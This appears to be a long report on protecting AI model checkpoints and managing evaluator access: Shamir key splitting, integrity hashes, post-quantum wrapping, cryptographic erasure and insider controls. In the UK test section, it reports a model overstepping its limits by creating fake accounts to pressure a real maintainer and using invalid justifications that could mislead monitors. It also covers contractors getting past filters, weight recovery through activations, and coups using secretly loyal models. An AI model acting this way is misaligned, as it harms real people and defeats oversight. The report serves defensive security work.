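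Researchers have also repeatedly extracted secrets from such environments, sometimes by attaching equipment to the machine. A cloud company's own staff have the best opportunity to do this, so confidential computing is weakest against some of the people it is meant to exclude. It is still worth using for near-final and helpful-only checkpoints, but the machines also need guards and locked rooms.

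### Splitting a key among several people

Researchers may need some checkpoints only once every few years. For these, the developer can split the key-encryption key into *n* shares and give them to different people, so that any *k* of them can rebuild it. The usual method, Shamir's secret sharing, hides the key in a curve. For a 3-of-5 split, a computer picks a random curve of the form

*f*(*x*) = *s* + *ax* + *bx*²

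where *s* is the key. The five shares are the values of *f* at *x* = 1 to 5. Any three points determine the curve, and therefore *s*. The arithmetic wraps around at a prime number, as hours wrap around at 12.

In a toy example with the prime 31, let *s* = 7, *a* = 3 and *b* = 2. The shares are then 12, 21, 3, 20 and 10. The holders of the first three can recover the key by calculating

3 × 12 − 3 × 21 + 3 = −24

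which equals 7 after adding 31. Two holders learn nothing, because for every possible key from 0 to 30 there is exactly one curve through their two points. A real key is far too large to guess, and the same holds for it.

A split has to guard against both collusion and loss. Suppose that over ten years each of five holders has a 2% chance of giving their share to a thief and a 5% chance of losing it, independently of the others. The chances for the key are:

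| Shares needed | A thief can rebuild the key | Nobody can rebuild the key |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 9.6% | 0.00003% |
| 2 of 5 | 0.38% | 0.003% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.008% | 0.12% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.00008% | 2.3% |
| 5 of 5 | Almost zero | 22.6% |

A 3-of-5 split keeps the risks of theft and loss low, because stealing the key takes three dishonest holders and destroying it means losing three shares. Both risks are higher if the holders share a weakness. If three of them report to the same manager, a single order could be enough to steal the key, and if three keep their shares in the same building, a single fire could destroy it.

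Combining three shares recreates the complete key, so the holders should do this inside an HSM and not on someone's laptop. Former employees may keep their shares, and a thief who recruits two of them needs only one more share. The developer should therefore create a new key-encryption key whenever a holder leaves, rewrap the data keys and issue new shares.

Splitting a key is impractical for files that people open every week, since three people would have to meet each time. A split key suits the two helpful-only models and any dangerous checkpoint saved before unlearning. These should have their own key-encryption key, because if they shared one with all 28 checkpoints in tier 1, the key holders would have to meet whenever someone needed any checkpoint in that tier.

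### Proving that a checkpoint is unchanged

An auditor who receives a three-year-old checkpoint needs to know that it is the file the developer originally saved. A failing disk can change a few weights, and someone might alter weights deliberately to hide what the model used to do. A RAND list of security controls for model weights recommends regular integrity checks using hashes, checksums and digital signatures.

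Authenticated encryption detects changes to a stored checkpoint. When the program encrypts a file, it also computes a short tag from the data and the key. If anyone without the key changes even one bit, the tag no longer matches and decryption fails. AES-GCM, the most common version, can encrypt only about 69 GB in one operation, so the program has to divide a 2 TB checkpoint into at least 30 pieces. Each piece's tag should also cover the checkpoint's name, the piece's position and the total number of pieces. Otherwise, someone could swap or remove whole pieces without causing an error.

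Authenticated encryption can't detect tampering by an insider who has the data key, because that person can alter the weights and make a valid new tag. Comparing the weights with a hash recorded when they were saved would reveal the change, unless the insider could replace the hash too. To prevent this, the developer digitally signs the hash with a private key that the archive's staff can't use, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key.

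The developer's own managers might still want to alter a checkpoint, and they control the signing key. The best protection is to send the hashes to an outside auditor at the time of training, since they are useless to a thief. The operator should record two hashes for each checkpoint. A hash of the encrypted file lets staff check stored copies every month without decrypting them. The second hash, of the unencrypted weights, stays valid when the developer changes the encryption.

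An auditor who can only query a running model can't rely on a matching hash, because the developer might have loaded a different model. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* describes a prototype that checks whether outputs come from a specific set of weights. While building it, the company began signing all its internal token traffic, which exposed one extremely rare and harmless error. Anthropic has not published results showing how well the check would withstand deliberate cheating.

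### Keeping an archive secret for decades

AES-256 should keep encrypted files secure for a very long time. An attacker would have to try up to 2²⁵⁶ keys, and even the best known quantum method would need around 2¹²⁸ steps, which is still impractical.

Wrapping may become insecure much sooner, depending on the method. Many systems wrap data keys with public-key methods such as RSA, because a training machine can then encrypt checkpoints without being able to decrypt any. But RSA relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers, and elliptic-curve methods rely on a related problem, and a large enough quantum computer could solve both. RSA also falls short of the EU Code's 256-bit standard at common key sizes. Regenscheid (2026), of NIST, rates RSA with 3,072-bit keys at only 128 bits of security, so a thief would attack the wrapping rather than the file's AES-256 encryption.

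A thief can copy an encrypted checkpoint and its wrapped key now and wait for a machine that can break the wrapping. Strengthening the archive's encryption later won't protect that copy. Barker and Barker therefore advise treating keys as possibly compromised if anyone unauthorised could have copied them while they were protected by a method that was later broken, even if the owner has since re-encrypted the data.

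NIST has proposed discouraging RSA and elliptic-curve methods after 2030 and banning them from its standards after 2035, according to Regenscheid. Ciphers such as AES would remain acceptable at 128 bits or more. The timetable was still a draft in August 2026, when NIST last updated its list of publications, *Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2017). But a later update to Ivezic's *NIST IR 8547* (2024) reports that a June 2026 executive order effectively makes 2030 a deadline for the US government's most important systems. None of this binds private AI developers, though it will influence which products suppliers sell.

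The simplest solution for an archive is to use AES-256 inside the HSM for wrapping as well, instead of a public-key method. If the archive needs a public-key method, for example to receive checkpoints from a distant data centre, it can use ML-KEM, a key-encapsulation mechanism that NIST standardised in 2024. NIST's *Recommendations for Key-Encapsulation Mechanisms* defines such a mechanism as a way for two parties to agree on a secret key over a public channel. The developer can combine ML-KEM with an elliptic-curve method, so that a thief has to break both, and should protect the network connections that carry checkpoints in the same way.

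For most checkpoints, this threat is less serious than it sounds. If a thief steals an encrypted checkpoint in 2026 and decrypts it with a quantum computer in 2038, freely available models will almost certainly have surpassed it years earlier. The threat is more serious for checkpoints that contain private text or dangerous knowledge missing from public models.

Someone who could forge an RSA signature in 2038 could replace a checkpoint and make the replacement look like the original from 2026. The developer can prevent this by re-signing the old hashes with a stronger method before RSA signatures can be forged, or by having an outside auditor keep a list of the hashes from 2026 onward.

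### Destroying a checkpoint by destroying its key

Overwriting a file is an unreliable way to delete it. Flash drives have spare storage cells that ordinary commands can't reach, and a cloud customer usually has no access to the physical disks. With cryptographic erasure, the operator destroys every copy of the key, which leaves the encrypted data unreadable. *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025) says that this typically takes a fraction of a second and may be the only effective option for cloud storage. Cryptographic erasure also makes encrypted copies on forgotten backups or stolen disks useless, provided nobody has kept the key.

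In their July 2025 draft for NIST, Chandramouli and Hibbard advise using the method only under certain conditions:

- The owner encrypted all the data before storing it. If the disk previously held an unencrypted version, traces may remain.
- The owner knows where the data key and its wrapping keys are, and can erase them.
- The owner destroys all copies of the data key, or destroys the wrapping keys that protect them.
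- If backups of the keys exist elsewhere, the owner is very confident about how people stored and managed them.

NIST published the final version two months later. According to NIST (2025), it adds guidance on erasing keys and clarifies when it may be acceptable to manage keys outside the storage device, as archives with an HSM normally do. BitRaser, a seller of erasure software, reports that the final version calls for at least 128-bit strength and detailed records of each erasure.

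If a backup contains a data key wrapped with RSA, destroying the RSA private key may not permanently erase the checkpoint. Years later, someone with a quantum computer could derive the private key from the public key and unwrap the data key. The operator also needs to find and delete the wrapped copies, or accept that risk.

### Finding leftover copies

Destroying an encryption key has no effect on unencrypted copies of a checkpoint, so the operator has to find those copies first, including any missing from the register.

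Caches are easy to miss because training software often saves each machine's part of a checkpoint to a local disk before uploading it. A 2 TB checkpoint split evenly across 1,000 machines leaves 2 GB on each. A scan that reports only groups of files above 100 GB would miss these pieces, so the operator should search for the hashes of individual pieces and add up the sizes of files with matching names across the cluster.

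Backups may include old snapshots of whole disks, and cloud services may keep "deleted" files for weeks so that customers can restore them. Research folders often contain converted versions of the checkpoint, which a search by file hash misses. It works better to search for the names and sizes of the model's layers, which most file formats store at the beginning of the file. The operator should also ask everyone who has opened the checkpoint, including outside testers, whether they trained new versions from it, because a lightly retrained copy is nearly the same model.

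One search is rarely enough. If five unrecorded copies of a checkpoint exist and a search has a 90% chance of finding each, the chance of finding all five is only 59%. A second search by a different method, with the same success rate, raises that chance to 95%.

### Deleting one checkpoint out of 200

Suppose the developer has just begun thinning the original 200 checkpoints and wants to delete number 57, from early in pretraining. It is one of 112 checkpoints in tier 3 that share a key-encryption key. Backups hold old copies of its wrapped data key, and the operator can't easily edit them. The safest approach is to replace the key-encryption key that all those copies depend on:

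1. Two people confirm that the retention schedule allows the deletion, that no investigation needs the file, and that its hash and test results are on record.
2. The operator cancels all permissions for checkpoint 57 and waits for running jobs to finish.
3. Staff search for leftover copies and erase them. They also look for the full training state from the same step, which contains the weights too.
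4. The HSM creates a new key-encryption key and rewraps the other 111 data keys with it.
5. Staff open several of the remaining checkpoints with the new key and compare their hashes with the records.
6. The HSM disables the old key-encryption key. After 30 days without problems, the operator destroys it, including every backup. If a backup is in 3-of-5 shares, destroying any three of them is enough.
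7. Staff try to open checkpoint 57 from an old backup, and confirm that they can't.
8. The operator deletes the 2 TB encrypted file and records the date, the method, the people involved and the identifiers of the destroyed keys.

Rewrapping takes seconds, while the search may take days. The operator can delete many checkpoints in one round, so reducing the 112 to 14 requires only one new key-encryption key. The record in the last step is useful if a key turns up later. Barker and Barker note that the identifier of a supposedly destroyed key can help an organisation work out which data the key protected.

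### Common failures

A reviewer can test for the usual mistakes without seeing any weights:

| Failure | Consequence | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| One data key for the whole archive | A single leak exposes everything, and nobody can erase just one checkpoint | Compare the number of data keys with the number of checkpoints |
| Unwrapped keys beside the data | A stolen backup contains all that a thief needs | Try to open a backup on a machine that can't reach the HSM |
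| Unencrypted scratch copies | Neither encryption nor erasure protects them | Scan research machines after a job has ended |
| Lost keys | The checkpoint is gone, along with any evidence in it | Restore a checkpoint from the backup keys once a year and check its hash |

Keys can accidentally end up stored beside the data. For example, an engineer may paste a key into a script so that an overnight job can run without the HSM, and the next backup then copies both the script and the checkpoint.

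Losing keys is the hardest failure to prevent because backing up keys conflicts with secure deletion. Barker and Barker advise keeping backup copies of keys for as long as anyone needs the data, but the operator must later find and destroy every copy. An archive should keep few backups, split each one into shares and list the location of every share.

A developer under investigation could also destroy 20 near-final checkpoints in a second by deleting their keys, then claim the keys were lost by accident. The HSM should therefore require two people to approve the destruction of any key, enforce the 30-day delay and notify someone outside the team that runs the archive. During an investigation, that person should be able to stop the destruction.

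## Letting people use unsafeguarded models without taking the files

A tester who asks a helpful-only model how to make a weapon may need to take only a page of text. The file permissions and egress limits that stop someone from copying a 2 TB checkpoint can't prevent this, so developers need separate controls to keep people who are allowed to run an unsafeguarded model from misusing it.

Under Appendix 3.4 of the EU Code, a company that has signed the Code must generally give evaluators access to the model version with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only model. Evaluators may also need the model's activations (the values it computes while producing an answer) and gradients (how its output would change if each weight changed slightly). Samwald and colleagues tell developers to consider the security risks of such access and protect the tests accordingly. They think 20 business days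 is long enough for most evaluations.

Appendix 3.5 extends this access to independent evaluators, who must have suitable security. A developer can omit independent evaluators only if its model is no riskier than one already judged acceptable, or if an early search finds no qualified evaluators.

British evaluators have less power to demand access. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) write in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, can't compel companies to share them and depends on their goodwill. Jones (2026) reported in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that Anthropic released the model without submitting it to AISI, the first time the company had bypassed the institute. An evaluator that depends on goodwill can hardly insist on deeper access than the developer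 offers.

### Five ways to give access

The arrangements below run from the least exposure to the most. Both query services are hardened interfaces.

| Arrangement | Tests of dangerous capabilities | Audits that retrain the model | Studies of internal activity | Methods nobody planned for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions submitted to staff | Yes, but slowly | If staff do the retraining | If staff do the analysis | Rarely |
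| Logged query service | Yes | With an added training function | No | No |
| Query service with activations | Yes | With an added training function | Yes | A few |
| Work in the developer's building | Yes | Yes | Yes | Most |
| Transfer of the weights | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Evaluators can submit questions to the developer's employees, who run the tests and send back the results. This can keep dangerous answers among people who already had access to the model. But the evaluators have to trust those employees to load the right checkpoint and make a real effort to bring out its abilities. If each round takes two days, 20 business days allow only ten rounds. Evidence collected by the developer can also be limited. In *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which covered part of Anthropic's February risk report, METR recommended that Anthropic survey more staff about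 their AI use and offer them more finely graded answers.

A logged query service lets evaluators send requests directly and follow up at once. It suits most tests of what a model can do, but a tester, or someone who has stolen a tester's login, can also make requests unrelated to the test. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes a 2026 case at Anthropic. A few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to get an API key, a credential that lets a program query a model. They used it to run models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, then among Anthropic's most capable.

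The contractors' route stayed open for several weeks, and for about two of those weeks it gave access to Mythos Preview with no blocking filters for biology. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, but it learned from an outside tip. Nobody took any weights. Mowshowitz thought the most likely harm was distillation, which means training another model on the original's answers. The new model can gain some of the original's skill without anyone copying the weights.

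Logs make such misuse easier to detect, but they can make an evaluation less independent. Under Appendix 3.5, developers shouldn't store or analyse an outside evaluator's requests and answers without express permission. One reason is that a company that knows the test questions could train its model to pass. One solution is to give the logs to a third party, which opens them only if an automatic alarm goes off or both sides agree. The evaluator should consent to this in writing before the tests begin.

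Access to activations helps evaluators find things that a model's answers don't show, such as the internal pattern linked to misalignment that OpenAI detected in models with perfect test scores. Activations also reveal more about the weights. In a simple layer with 8,000 inputs, each output is a weighted sum:

*y* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₈₀₀₀*x*₈₀₀₀

Anyone who records a layer's inputs and one of its outputs for 8,000 sufficiently different tokens has 8,000 equations for that output's 8,000 unknown weights, and can solve for them up to rounding error. If the layer has 8,000 outputs, the same tokens are enough to recover all 64 million of its weights. The full recording contains 128 million numbers, twice as many as the layer, so an egress limit still slows the theft. The developer can make the theft harder by showing activations only at points separated by more complicated calculations.

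Evaluators who work in the developer's building can try methods that no engineer has written a function for, such as comparing the weights of two checkpoints directly. They are effectively insiders, so they need the same background checks as employees. Guards can stop them from carrying out a drive, but they can still remember the model's answers. The developer's staff can also see what the evaluators are testing, which may make the evaluation less independent.

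Evaluators who receive the weights can run any audit, but the developer can no longer cut off their access or be sure that they have deleted every copy. If the evaluator's servers have a 5% annual chance of theft, a three-month loan adds a risk of about 1.3%, the same as keeping the weights for 13 years in a vault with a 0.1% annual chance. A loan may be acceptable for an old checkpoint that downloadable models have clearly surpassed. For a helpful-only version of a current model, evaluators can do nearly everything they need through a query service with extra functions and some visits to the developer's site.

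### Eleven months without biological filters

Anthropic's largest known lapse in supervised access is the biological filter failure mentioned earlier. It affected the company's human-feedback platforms, where people talk with models and rate their answers for training. From May 2025, when Anthropic first released models with the filters, until April 2026, the filters did not run on any of the platforms' roughly 133 million exchanges.

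According to The Next Web's account of the August 2026 risk report, the cause was a flag meant only for internal use, which switched off both blocking and recording. Staff could find suspicious exchanges only by going back to the raw transcripts.

Outside vendors had vetted the roughly 50,000 people with access. Many of these vendors could not have screened out even the less capable attackers that Anthropic worries about, who are individuals or small groups seeking known chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic thinks such a person could probably have been hired by one of the vendors, for example as a red-teamer. Yet Anthropic's February report, published while the gap was still open, listed manual vetting of users with filter exemptions among its safeguards. Anthropic has since acknowledged that the report overlooked the human-feedback platforms.

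After the gap ended in April, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people had sent during those months. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high-risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate red-teaming exercises. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts. They found a handful of conversations with possible harmful uses but no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short.

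That conclusion is plausible, but the review was weakest where a careful attacker would have hidden. Even though a check of 30 of the 378 transcripts found nothing, up to about 34 of the 378 could still be bad, at the 95% confidence level, and a red-teaming job was the cover that Anthropic itself considered likely to work. The Next Web doesn't mention anyone manually reading the 757 transcripts from the company's own teams. Anthropic raised its assessment of the biological risk in February from "very low" to "low", and said the discovery made other unknown gaps of this kind more likely.

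An operator can guard against the same failure by using separate settings for blocking and recording, so that an exemption from the filters never turns off logging. Each exemption should name a person and an end date. A daily count of unfiltered requests would also have helped in this case, because the platforms handled about 400,000 exchanges a day, far more than a short list of approved biology testers could produce.

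### The UK test that reached real people

AI models can exceed their permission too, just as people can. In July 2026, AISI gave several models a hacking exercise in which they had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had switched off some of the developers' safeguards against hacking and connected the models to the open internet to see what they could do with an attacker's tools.

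The most serious run was the malicious-code attack mentioned earlier. According to AISI (2026), Mythos 5 created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer of a real software project into accepting the code. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the maintainer refused. AISI found no real-world harm.

AISI's *Incident Report* counts 122 runs of the exercise, 10 of which involved unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Nine of those 10 were among the 43 runs with Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). That is a rate of 21%, compared with about 1% for the other models together.

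AISI's security team discovered the problem on July 28, when it noticed unusual data transfers leaving the research systems, and contained the incident within about an hour. Out-Law, a legal news service, reports that AISI ended the tests and disabled access to the models for all users the same day. The institute listed five factors that may have contributed, including the missing safeguards, the internet connection and the lack of explicit instructions about what the agents mustn't do online.

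Clearer instructions might help, but later experiments suggest they wouldn't be enough. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the test in a simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the exercise. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar behaviour, though less prominently. Such justifications could mislead a monitor that reads the model's reasoning, so the network has to block the attack whatever the model concludes.

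AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests for about two months. By October it had tightened internet access, added live monitoring and reconsidered how it designs the tests, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It also searched about 40,000 older transcripts for similar behaviour it might have missed.

Such searches can also miss incidents. Anthropic found three cases of Claude models entering real systems by scanning about 141,000 transcripts of its hacking tests. A fourth case, which dated from January and involved an early version of Opus 4.6, came to light only in August, in transcripts that the first scan had left out. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that one outside partner had built the tests behind all four cases, and that the instructions told the models they were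 offline. Before each test, someone should therefore try to reach the internet from inside the test environment and confirm that the attempt fails.

Anthropic has since asked every organisation that tests its pre-release models with reduced hacking safeguards to commit to best practices. An archive's operator should make this commitment a condition of access and hold its own staff to the same practices.

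### Insiders who might use a model to gain power

A developer can dismiss a contractor or disconnect an agent, but restraining its own leaders is much harder. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that advanced AI could let a very small group seize power, even in an established democracy. Coups have usually needed the cooperation of many people, including soldiers, officials and technical staff, who could stop one if enough of them refused. AI systems could do much of these people's work instead.

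Senior people at an AI company might have exclusive access to the best models for hacking, weapons development, persuasion and planning. They might also train later models to be secretly loyal to them. A helpful-only model is trained to comply with such requests, some of which a safety-trained model might refuse. If only a few people could run the helpful-only model, there might also be no witnesses to how they used it.

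Nobody is known to have attempted this, and the full scenario requires AI that can replace large numbers of skilled people. The route through secretly loyal models may work with less capable AI. Claude already writes a large majority of the code merged into Anthropic's production systems, so an insider who can misdirect coding agents like it could affect the tools that build the next model.

If a company's leaders order an engineer to retrain a model so that it stops refusing requests, they create a witness and probably a record. Opening an existing helpful-only model may create neither. Critics still have a strong objection that refusals are a poor defence against leaders, who can have them removed for a few hundred dollars or divide a plan into innocent-looking requests. Rules for helpful-only models are therefore worth having only if they also cover the retraining of other checkpoints.

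The simplest rule is to grant each permission only for a stated purpose, such as "biology tests on this checkpoint until March 31". Reviewers can then compare users' requests to the model with that purpose. A request for a plan to influence an election would stand out in a biology project, though not in a study of political persuasion.

A second person should approve what the model will be used for. Approvers shouldn't work for the person making the request, so requests from top managers should go to a board committee or an outside auditor. This rule is meant to stop people from using their authority to get approval, so it fails if the chief executive can overrule the approver. Approving whole projects instead of individual requests keeps delays short for safety researchers, who are among the main users of these models.

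The logs need to be outside the user's control, and for senior staff that means outside the control of anyone they manage. Checking every request is practical because so few people need helpful-only models. If 20 testers each send 500 requests a day and an automatic monitor flags 0.5% of the 10,000, a reviewer has 50 to read, which takes less than two hours at two minutes each. But testing for dangerous capabilities produces many alarming requests, so the monitor has to flag departures from the approved purpose rather than every mention of a pathogen.

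A developer can also make variants that drop refusals only in the field being tested, so that someone testing hacking would get much less help with a pathogen. Hadetskyi and colleagues edited Kimi K2 selectively, leaving most of its refusals on chemical and biological topics in place, which suggests that this approach is feasible but imperfect.

Narrow variants have their own drawbacks. Some refusals remain in the tested field, so the developer still needs to compare each variant with a fully helpful-only version. Five variants of a trillion-weight model would add 10 TB of dangerous files if each were a complete model. If they were small LoRA files instead, several together might help a thief recover the original weights. A variant limited to hacking could still be very useful to someone who wants to seize power.

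### What is known about developers' own rules

Developers have published much more about monitoring AI agents than about which employees may run helpful-only models. In its February report, Anthropic does separately assess the behavior of a variant of Opus 4.6 with reduced refusals. The company also reviewed the unreleased Model 2 before using it internally, and first deployed it only where controls were better. Mowshowitz notes that the review was short, consisted mostly of discussions among key staff, and relied largely on evidence from older checkpoints.

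Anthropic's internal monitoring mainly looks for models that deceive their users, sabotage their tasks or weaken the company's security. A model that faithfully carries out a dishonest employee's plan might trigger few alerts. According to the August report, the monitoring also excludes some non-coding use, though the company logs most of it. An employee who used a model to plan blackmail or propaganda might therefore leave a record that nobody reads. A METR staff member who tested the monitoring found several new weaknesses, none as severe as those Anthropic already knew about.

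Anthropic is also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections than its high-risk tests now have. These should prevent some mistakes, but they may not stop an employee who deliberately tries to get around them.

Regulators may learn more than the public about the risks of developers' internal model use. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues report in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. They write that California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU Code all require developers to plan for the risks of internal use and report on them. Under the reporting standard they propose, developers would give regulators most of the information about insider threats in confidence, because publishing it could help a dishonest employee.

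A reviewer with confidential access should ask how many people ran a helpful-only model in the past month and for what purposes, how many applications the approvers rejected, and whether anyone outside the chief executive's control read the logs. A general policy doesn't provide these details.
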